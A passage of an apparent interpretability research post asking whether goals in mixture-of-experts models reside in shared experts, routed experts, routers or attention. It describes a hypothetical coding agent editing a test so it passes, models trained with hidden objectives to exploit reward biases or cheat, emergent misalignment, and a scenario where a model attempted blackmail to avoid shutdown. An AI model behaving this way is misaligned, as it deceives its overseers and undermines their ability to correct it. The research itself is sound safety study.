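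The MoE design also somewhat favours heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computation time to discourage mesa-optimisers, because training can work out useful rules in advance and store them. An MoE model has far more room for stored rules than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token. But Hubinger and colleagues also say that larger capacity widens the range of algorithms that training can find, including search.

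A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argues that specialised methods will usually beat general ones. Stockfish, a chess program, combines search with heuristics for judging who is likely to win. If its goal became to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those heuristics and its stored endgame tables would be of little use. johnswentworth, by contrast, argues that many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps in finding a route to any destination.

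Which comparison is better affects what we would find in a routed expert. If it is Stockfish, the goal is built into the heuristics, and removing the experts that hold them would remove much of the goal. If it is route-finding, routed experts could hold knowledge that is useful for any goal, and removing them would leave the model's goal in place but make the model less competent at pursuing it.

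*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to locate and redirect the goals of a small agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simple simulated world. According to the companion write-up, *Searching for Goals*, the agent had reflexes that depended on its current goal, and the researcher could partly redirect them. He found no long-range reasoning that he could point at a new goal. An agent this small may not have needed such reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

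Shard theory and routed experts both involve activation by context, but this similarity is weak evidence that goal-directed computation sits in routed experts. Any feed-forward network contains hidden units that respond only to certain inputs, so a shared expert can hold influences that operate only in some contexts, even though the expert always runs.

### How much of an expert could a rare behaviour fill?

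Load balancing creates a difficulty for the idea of a routed expert devoted to a goal. Under perfect balance, each routed expert in a layer that picks 6 of 64 receives about 9.4% of tokens. Suppose a goal-directed behaviour occurs on 0.1% of tokens, and one expert runs on every one of them. The behaviour then fills

$$\frac{0.1\%}{9.4\%} \approx 1.1\%$$

of that expert's load. The other 99% consists of other tokens, probably of many different kinds if superposed specialisation is right. Deleting the expert would remove the behaviour's share of its work together with everything else it does.

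The figure depends on three assumptions, and relaxing any of them helps the case for routed experts:

- **Balanced load.** Balancing penalties are often weak. If the expert received only a tenth of its equal share, the behaviour would fill about 11% of its load.
- **The number of experts.** A router that picks 8 of 256 gives each expert 3.1% of tokens, so the same behaviour would fill 3.2%.
- **The frequency of the behaviour.** Text that an agent produces during reinforcement learning may contain far more goal-directed behaviour than web pages do. If the behaviour occurred on 5% of those tokens, it could fill about half of an expert's load at that stage.

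A small share of the load can also be enough to learn from, since 0.1% of a training run of 2 trillion tokens is 2 billion tokens. A behaviour that makes up only 1% of an expert's load need not be hard to find either. If the expert ran on every token of the behaviour, it would run there about eleven times as often as on average text. Researchers would notice this contrast if they could tell which tokens belonged to the behaviour, but that may be the hardest step for a goal that leaves no obvious trace in the text.

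So the calculation counts against a dedicated goal expert, but not against goal-directed computation in routed experts that do many other things as well.

### The case for neither kind of expert

Experts process each token separately, and in the layer equations of Dai and colleagues, only attention combines vectors from different positions. If a model forms a plan at one token and acts on it fifty tokens later, no expert can carry the plan between those tokens on its own.

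The residual stream carries information from layer to layer within a position. A plan that lasts longer than one token must therefore reach later positions through attention to vectors the model computed at earlier positions, or through text that the model writes and then reads. It usually depends on both, because the model also needs attention to read text from earlier positions.

A shared expert also cannot run a search process repeatedly while the model processes a single token. Shared experts process every token, but each layer has its own. DeepSeekMoE 16B has two in each of 27 layers, which makes 54 networks with separate weights. Each runs once per token, so the same expert cannot solve one subproblem, receive the answer and then work on the next before the model finishes that token.

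Attention does not remove this limit, because it passes information only to higher layers. The output of an expert in layer 20 can influence later positions from layer 21 onwards. It can reach layer 5 only by becoming part of the written text, which the model processes from the first layer again. A model running a search that calls itself repeatedly must therefore either write out intermediate results or have similar machinery in several layers.

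Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimisers to be more likely in models that can save and recall results, because this gives a model more time to compute. A language model that reasons in writing can do this. Vendrov thinks the recursive structure of search makes search more likely only in recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and he excludes transformers. But a transformer that reads its own text also feeds results back, one token at a time.

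This argument is the best of the three in one respect, because the restriction on experts follows from the equations, whatever the outcome of training. However, it concerns how plans move between tokens, not where the model makes them. Once attention has brought the relevant facts into one token's vector, a single expert could compare two options and favour one.

A model may be able to pursue a lasting goal while carrying forward only the facts of the situation. If an expert's weights produce a preference for pleasing the user whenever the situation allows it, the model can recompute that preference at each token. This would look like a persistent goal to an observer, although the model would carry no record of it between positions. The model does need to carry forward plans for a particular situation, because the weights cannot contain them in advance.

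### The router as part of the policy

The router decides which experts can influence a token, so it also shapes behaviour. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) warns that when developers train experts and routers together for safety, training can reduce the safety loss through routing changes alone. The experts that matter most for safety may then receive no proper update. They could remain capable of unwanted behaviour while the router mostly avoids them, and a later change in routing might bring that behaviour back.

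A standard router cannot plan its choices over several tokens. Rodriguez and Mendoza (2025), in *LogitRouter*, call this "myopic routing", because each token's route is independent of other routing decisions. This independence is not complete, since earlier experts change the residual stream, which later layers and later tokens take in through attention, so past routing can affect future routing indirectly. But any plan that influences the router must already be in the vector it scores.

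Routers also choose poorly at the points where planning might matter most. Yoon and colleagues took correct reasoning texts and compared the router's choice at each token with alternative sets of experts that needed the same computation. They scored each set by the probability it gave to the text's next token. The router tended to choose well on tokens where the model was confident, but on the uncertain tokens that drive hard reasoning, its choices were uninformative and better sets of experts were available. They found this in four models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts, and OLMoE, which does not.

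If uncertain tokens are often the ones at which a model decides what to do next, this counts against the idea that the router reliably selects a planning expert when there is something to plan. Routed experts could still do planning, since a model can use an expert without using the best one.

### A coding agent at one token

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix a rounding error in an online shop. The agent changes the code and runs the tests, and one of them fails because it expects 19.99 and gets 20.00. The agent could repair the code or change the number in the test. It has begun a command to edit a file, and the next token will be either "src", the folder with the code, or "tests".

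The agent might aim to make its tests pass, whether or not the shop works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes policies that learn a similar kind of goal, tied to the mechanism that delivers their feedback, such as the reward a supervisor records. Training that rewards passing tests could reinforce this aim, because editing a test earns the same reward as fixing the code unless someone checks.

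Each component could contribute something to the choice of "tests":

| Component | Possible contribution at this token |
|---|---|
| Attention | Brings in the user's request, the error message and anything the agent has written about its plan |
| Shared experts | Register that a task is unfinished, or favour whichever action would end it soonest |
| Routed experts | Supply knowledge of test files, folder names and ways to change an expected value |
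| Router | Selects experts that deal with editing tests instead of experts that deal with rounding |
| Written text | Holds an earlier decision, such as "I'll update the expected value" |

All of the contributions from attention and experts enter one sum. Let $w$ be the difference between the output vectors for "tests" and "src", so that $w \cdot v$ is the amount by which a vector $v$ favours "tests". Leaving out the final rescaling and the small part from the input embedding, the total preference is

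$$\Delta = \sum_{l} w \cdot \big(A_l + S_l + R_l\big),$$

where $A_l$, $S_l$ and $R_l$ are the outputs of attention, shared experts and gated routed experts in layer $l$. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attention contributes 0.4 in total, shared experts 0.5 and routed experts 1.1. Then $\Delta = 2.0$, and "tests" is $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "src". Without the direct contribution of the routed experts, it would be only $e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$ times as likely.

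The routed experts might only encode that the file's path starts with "tests", so we can't conclude that the goal is mostly in them. The agent might have settled on editing the test much earlier. If it had already written "I'll update the expected value", almost any competent model would go on to choose the same folder, whatever its goals. The decisive token could be an ordinary one, such as "update" in that sentence.

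We also need to establish that the agent is pursuing an outcome, since it may just have a habit of editing whatever number an error message mentions. Researchers could tell the agent that the system will restore the original tests before running them. An agent with only the habit should edit the test anyway, while one that is trying to make the tests pass should stop editing them and look for another way, perhaps by making the code return 19.99 in this one case.

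If the agent did change course, researchers could look for the components responsible. They would run it with and without the warning, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and see whether the choice changed. Copying the output of attention would probably change it, but this would be hard to interpret because the warning reaches the token through attention. A change after copying only the shared experts' output would be more informative, especially if the same experts had this effect in tasks unrelated to code. Even then, the shared experts might be passing on a conclusion from an earlier layer.

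## Where goal-relevant behaviour has been located in mixture-of-experts models

Most experiments on trained models test simpler behaviour than a coding agent's choice between fixing code and editing a test. Researchers change a few experts and check whether the model reasons differently or relies more on a supplied text. Research on harmful behaviour across many topics is more relevant to goals but provides less evidence about experts.

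### Amplifying two experts in reasoning models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, looked for "cognitive experts" that control how a model reasons. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has shared experts, and Qwen3-235B, which has none. Both models write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. The researchers scored each routed expert by how closely its use coincides with the opening marker, using

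$$\mathrm{nPMI}(x,i) = \frac{\log_2\big(p(i\mid x)/p(i)\big)}{-\log_2 p(x,i)}.$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of all tokens on which expert $i$ runs, $p(i \mid x)$ is its share on marker $x$, and $p(x,i)$ is the share of tokens that are that marker and also use the expert. A score of 1 means the two always occur together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers subtracted the expert's scores for the closing marker and for "Alternatively", a word with which R1 often switches to another approach. They then multiplied the gates of the two highest-scoring experts by 64 whenever the router picked them.

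| Model | Shared experts | Test | Unchanged model | Two experts amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

Each test has only 30 problems, so each of R1's ten-point gains amounts to three problems. If three answers change, all three will change in the same direction by chance one time in four. Wang and colleagues also used AIME 2024 to choose the experts and the multiplier, after trying 45 combinations, so only the AIME 2025 scores test the method on new problems.

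The comparison with two random experts in R1 is more persuasive. Over the seven multipliers from 2 to 128, the chosen pair averaged 79 on AIME 2024 and the random pair averaged 70. But the random experts were matched to the chosen ones only in number, so they may run less often or produce smaller outputs. The intervention is also very large. If eight experts have equal gates of 1/8, multiplying one gate by 64 gives that expert about nine times the combined weight of the other seven. At a multiplier of 512, amplifying the chosen pair lowered the score to 46.7.

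Amplifying the experts may work mainly by making R1 less likely to abandon an approach. The researchers also made R1 less likely to write words such as "Alternatively", without changing any expert. It then scored 80.0 on AIME 2024 and 73.3 on AIME 2025, solving only one problem fewer in total than with the amplified experts. The two experts might therefore affect the wording that leads to a change of approach without evaluating the approaches.

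The same pair of experts ranked highest in both mathematics and physics, but amplifying it lowered R1's physics score from 91.9 to 89.5, raised its chemistry score from 49.5 to 50.4 and left biology at 79.0. These mixed effects make a general role less certain than the rankings might suggest, and they support Wang and colleagues' caution in calling the cognitive expert a hypothetical construct.

### Choosing between a supplied text and memory

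A model's tendency to rely on supplied evidence over memory can apply to any subject. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, by Jun Bai and colleagues, examines whether particular routed experts support this broad disposition. The researchers argue that load balancing hides such experts, so they first trained only the router, on tasks that require reading a passage.

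One of their tests, NQ-Swap, replaces the true answer in a passage with a false one, so a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the passage's answer.

| Model | Shared experts | Original router | Retrained router |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Yes | 27.4 | 82.2 |
| OLMoE | No | 28.1 | 76.4 |
| MiniCPM-MoE | Probably not | 42.8 | 71.7 |
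| Mixtral 8x7B | No | 16.3 | 64.1 |

Changing which routed experts were selected greatly changed the behaviour, even in a model whose shared experts stayed the same. The behaviour may still depend on the shared experts under either router.

Some of the improvement probably comes from shorter answers. Before the change, OLMoE scored 28.1 on NQ-Swap for exact matches and 40.5 on a measure that gives credit for partial matches. Afterwards it scored 76.4 and 77.8. The gap almost disappeared, as we would expect if the model had learned to give the answer without extra words.

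Bai and colleagues then switched off the experts that the retrained router picked most often. Exact matches fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM-MoE. Switching off the same number of experts favoured by the original router did less damage, but this control has the same weakness as the random-expert control in R1, because the retrained router relies less on these experts. The test also left out DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only one of the four that certainly has shared experts.

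After the router changed, the last token also attended more to the passage, especially to the answer within it, in the middle and later layers of OLMoE and MiniCPM-MoE. The attention layers' parameters were the same, so the newly selected experts must have changed the vectors from which attention calculates its weights. The models' preference for the passage therefore depended on both the experts and attention.

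There is also no sign of one fixed group of faithfulness experts. In OLMoE and MiniCPM-MoE, different sets of questions produced clearly different patterns of expert use. A router trained on one set of questions still improved performance on others, so the change was fairly general.

### Emergent misalignment with and without shared experts

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In the original example, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to express wishes to harm people in answers unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment is closer to a general goal than a reasoning style is, though a model could also produce such answers by adopting a hostile persona without pursuing any outcome.

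Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and a control version on secure code, then gave both versions 240 unfinished sentences on unrelated subjects. Another language model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They measured the effect of insecure code as the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's, which removes any general damage from training on code.

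Only two models showed emergent misalignment in both training runs. The differences were 3.06 and 4.42 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has shared experts, and 1.02 and 1.21 points for Qwen3-235B, which has none. Shared experts are therefore not necessary for emergent misalignment. They might still make it stronger, but DeepSeek-V3.1 is also almost three times as large as Qwen3-235B and comes from a different developer, either of which could explain its larger differences.

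Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the strength of the effect, counting all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models. This choice matters because DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B use only 37 and 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the dense Llama-3.1-70B, which showed the effect in just one of its two runs. If size is the cause, the relevant measure seems to be total capacity, most of which is in the routed experts, but two models are too few to establish this.

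The experiment does not locate the behaviour, because training could change both attention and feed-forward layers. Because the researchers used LoRA, they could remove the trained changes to attention, shared experts or routed experts one group at a time and rate the answers again, which could take fairly little compute. In both of DeepSeek-V3.1's runs, the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before misalignment appeared. Comparing that checkpoint with later ones would help separate the parts that learned to write insecure code from those involved in the wider misalignment.

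### Directions in the residual stream

A disposition may be easier to find as a direction in the residual stream than as a component. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activations before and after narrow training. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on unrelated test prompts. This overlap could explain how training on one subject affects others.

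*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides a comparison from a dense model, Llama-3.3-70B. Training on risky financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Pushing the trained model's activations along an honesty direction extracted from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. It also raised the score on a separate honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% or 74.6%, above the original model's 56.3%. The original honesty direction evidently still worked after the harmful training, but it only partly reversed the rise in misaligned answers.

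Such a direction does not identify the parts of a model that produce it, because they all add to the same residual stream. In a mixture-of-experts model, steering could also change which experts run. Adding a vector $\alpha v$ before a router changes the raw score of expert $i$ by

$$\alpha\,(e_i \cdot v),$$

if we ignore rescaling. Researchers would have to repeat the test with the router's choices held fixed to tell whether steering works by changing what experts receive or by selecting different ones.

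*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimated a misalignment direction for several separately trained versions of a model and ranked the attention heads. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were at the same locations in every version. This makes attention a plausible part of the explanation, but a ranking of attention heads cannot show that experts matter less.

### A widely read common representation

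Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed evidence that many parts of a model use a common set of representations, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains it by comparing it to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

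The researchers studied Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it is not publicly known whether these are dense or mixture-of-experts models. The study can therefore support an argument about transformers in general, but it cannot show how shared and routed experts divide the work.

Their method measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would affect the final layer at that token and later ones. Averaged over tokens and a thousand texts, this gives a matrix

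$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Combined with the model's output matrix, it gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Adding a word's direction makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. The researchers use "J-space" for the vectors that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

These directions affect reasoning as well as wording. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" active internally without writing it. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of swap on 90 prompts, using separately measured representations of the unspoken concept. Swapping only the part inside J-space changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the part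 outside, which was much larger, did so in only 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting J-space.

Several later operations can also use the same direction. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength.

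Attention helps distribute these representations. Switching off the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that best copied J-space directions reduced how often the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in those layers had no such effect.

#### Hidden objectives

Gurnee and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its internal readout at the start of its answers to all sorts of prompts, including a request to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in the readout of a control model without this objective. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its readout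 on ordinary programming requests, but not on other prompts.

The first objective was therefore detectable in every kind of context tested, and the second in only some. Neither result shows that the words caused the behaviour.

A different experiment did change behaviour. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13. The model's recognition that the scenario was artificial had evidently helped to prevent blackmail, although it still made no attempt in most of the altered runs.

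#### What this means for experts

A broad goal could affect a whole answer without depending on an always-active expert. A routed expert could run on one token and write something like "the user wants the tests to pass" into the residual stream. Attention could then make this information available at many later tokens, where other experts would act on it.

Shared experts could still be the main readers or writers of such representations. *J-Space* reports that feed-forward layers amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Researchers could make the same measurement separately for each shared and routed expert in an open mixture-of-experts model, and the result would not depend on how often the router picks that expert. Such a study looks practical because *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

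Some goal-directed behaviour might also bypass J-space. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer about which language a passage was in but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might be similarly automatic.

### Why searches tend to miss shared experts

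The studies of reasoning and context faithfulness looked only at routed experts. Routed experts are convenient to study because researchers can see when the router picks them, and can switch them off or amplify them by changing their gates. Researchers could switch off or amplify a shared expert just as easily by multiplying its output by a constant.

The search for cognitive experts could not have found a shared expert even if one controlled all of a model's reasoning. A shared expert runs on every token, so $p(i \mid x) = p(i) = 1$ for every marker. Its score is then

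$$\frac{\log_2 1}{-\log_2 p(x)} = 0,$$

whatever the expert contributes. The study of context faithfulness has the same limitation, because it ranked experts by how often the retrained router picked them. An expert that always runs cannot become more frequent on any task.

Methods that measure outputs do find shared experts. Half of the super experts in DeepSeek-R1 are shared, and most of the highest-scoring neurons for factual recall in Qwen1.5-MoE are in shared experts. These studies concern numerical stability and facts, not goals, but they suggest that the absence of shared experts from the other searches is not reliable evidence that they matter less.

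If shared experts were added to the usual tests, they could look more important than routed experts for any behaviour, including goal pursuit. Removing a shared expert causes a larger disturbance because it affects every token and the router cannot choose a substitute.

### An experiment that could separate the views

A fair test would start with pairs of models that differ only in whether one expert is shared. Both models in a pair would have the same data and the same number of active parameters, but the training settings would be tuned separately for each design. EMO has already trained one such pair.

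The researchers would then give both models the same objectives:

- **A broad objective**, such as getting users to choose a fictional company's products whatever they ask about.
- **A context-limited objective**, which is the same aim but applies only when the user asks for help with programming.

Both need training examples in which different actions serve the objective. If mentioning the company would put the user off, a model pursuing the sale would say something else, but a model that had only learned to mention the company would fail. All parameters should be free to change, because a method such as gradient routing would fix in advance where the behaviour is located.

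Next, the researchers would disable attention, shared experts and routed experts in turn by replacing each output with its average over ordinary text instead of zero. They would also have to control for the size of the resulting change. If replacing an expert's output changes the residual stream by a vector $\delta$, a control run would add a random vector of the same length at the same layer and token. When comparing groups of components, the researchers would scale the changes to equal lengths. They should run every test both with the router's later choices held fixed and with those choices free to change.

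The result should also separate loss of the objective from loss of competence. Let $G_C$ be the share of goal-directed behaviour that remains after disabling component group $C$, and $K_C$ the share of general ability that remains on the same tasks. Let $G_M$ and $K_M$ be the shares left by the matched control. The effect specific to the objective is

$$E_C = (G_M - G_C) - (K_M - K_C).$$

For example, disabling the shared experts might leave 40% of the goal-directed behaviour and 80% of the ability, while the control leaves 90% and 85%, respectively. The specific effect would be $0.50 - 0.05 = 0.45$. If both fell equally relative to the control, the effect would be zero.

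The main views make different predictions. The last row covers the argument that plans depend mainly on attention between tokens.

| View | Broad objective | Context-limited objective | Model without shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared experts do general work | Largest effect from shared experts | Largest effect from routed experts used for programming | Broad objective moves to attention or is copied across routed experts |
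| A general core forms among routed experts | Largest effect from a few routed experts that run in every subject | Larger effect from routed experts outside the core | Nearly the same core carries the broad objective |
| Experts handle many unrelated features | Small specific effect from any single expert, larger from selected neurons | Same pattern, with a different set of neurons | Little change |
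| Attention carries plans | Largest effect from attention, especially when the plan and action are far apart | Same pattern, but only in programming tasks | Little change |

A large effect from shared experts on the broad objective would be much stronger evidence if they had little effect on the limited objective. If they affected both objectives equally, they might be supplying something any objective needs, such as recognising what the user has asked for. The results could also be mixed, with shared experts helping to form a plan that attention carries.

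Model size may be the main practical difficulty. Consistent emergent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and training matched pairs of that size would be very expensive. Smaller pairs could learn an objective from direct training, as the deliberately misaligned models did, but they might pursue it using simple heuristics that larger models do not need. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether where the behaviour is located changes as models become more capable.
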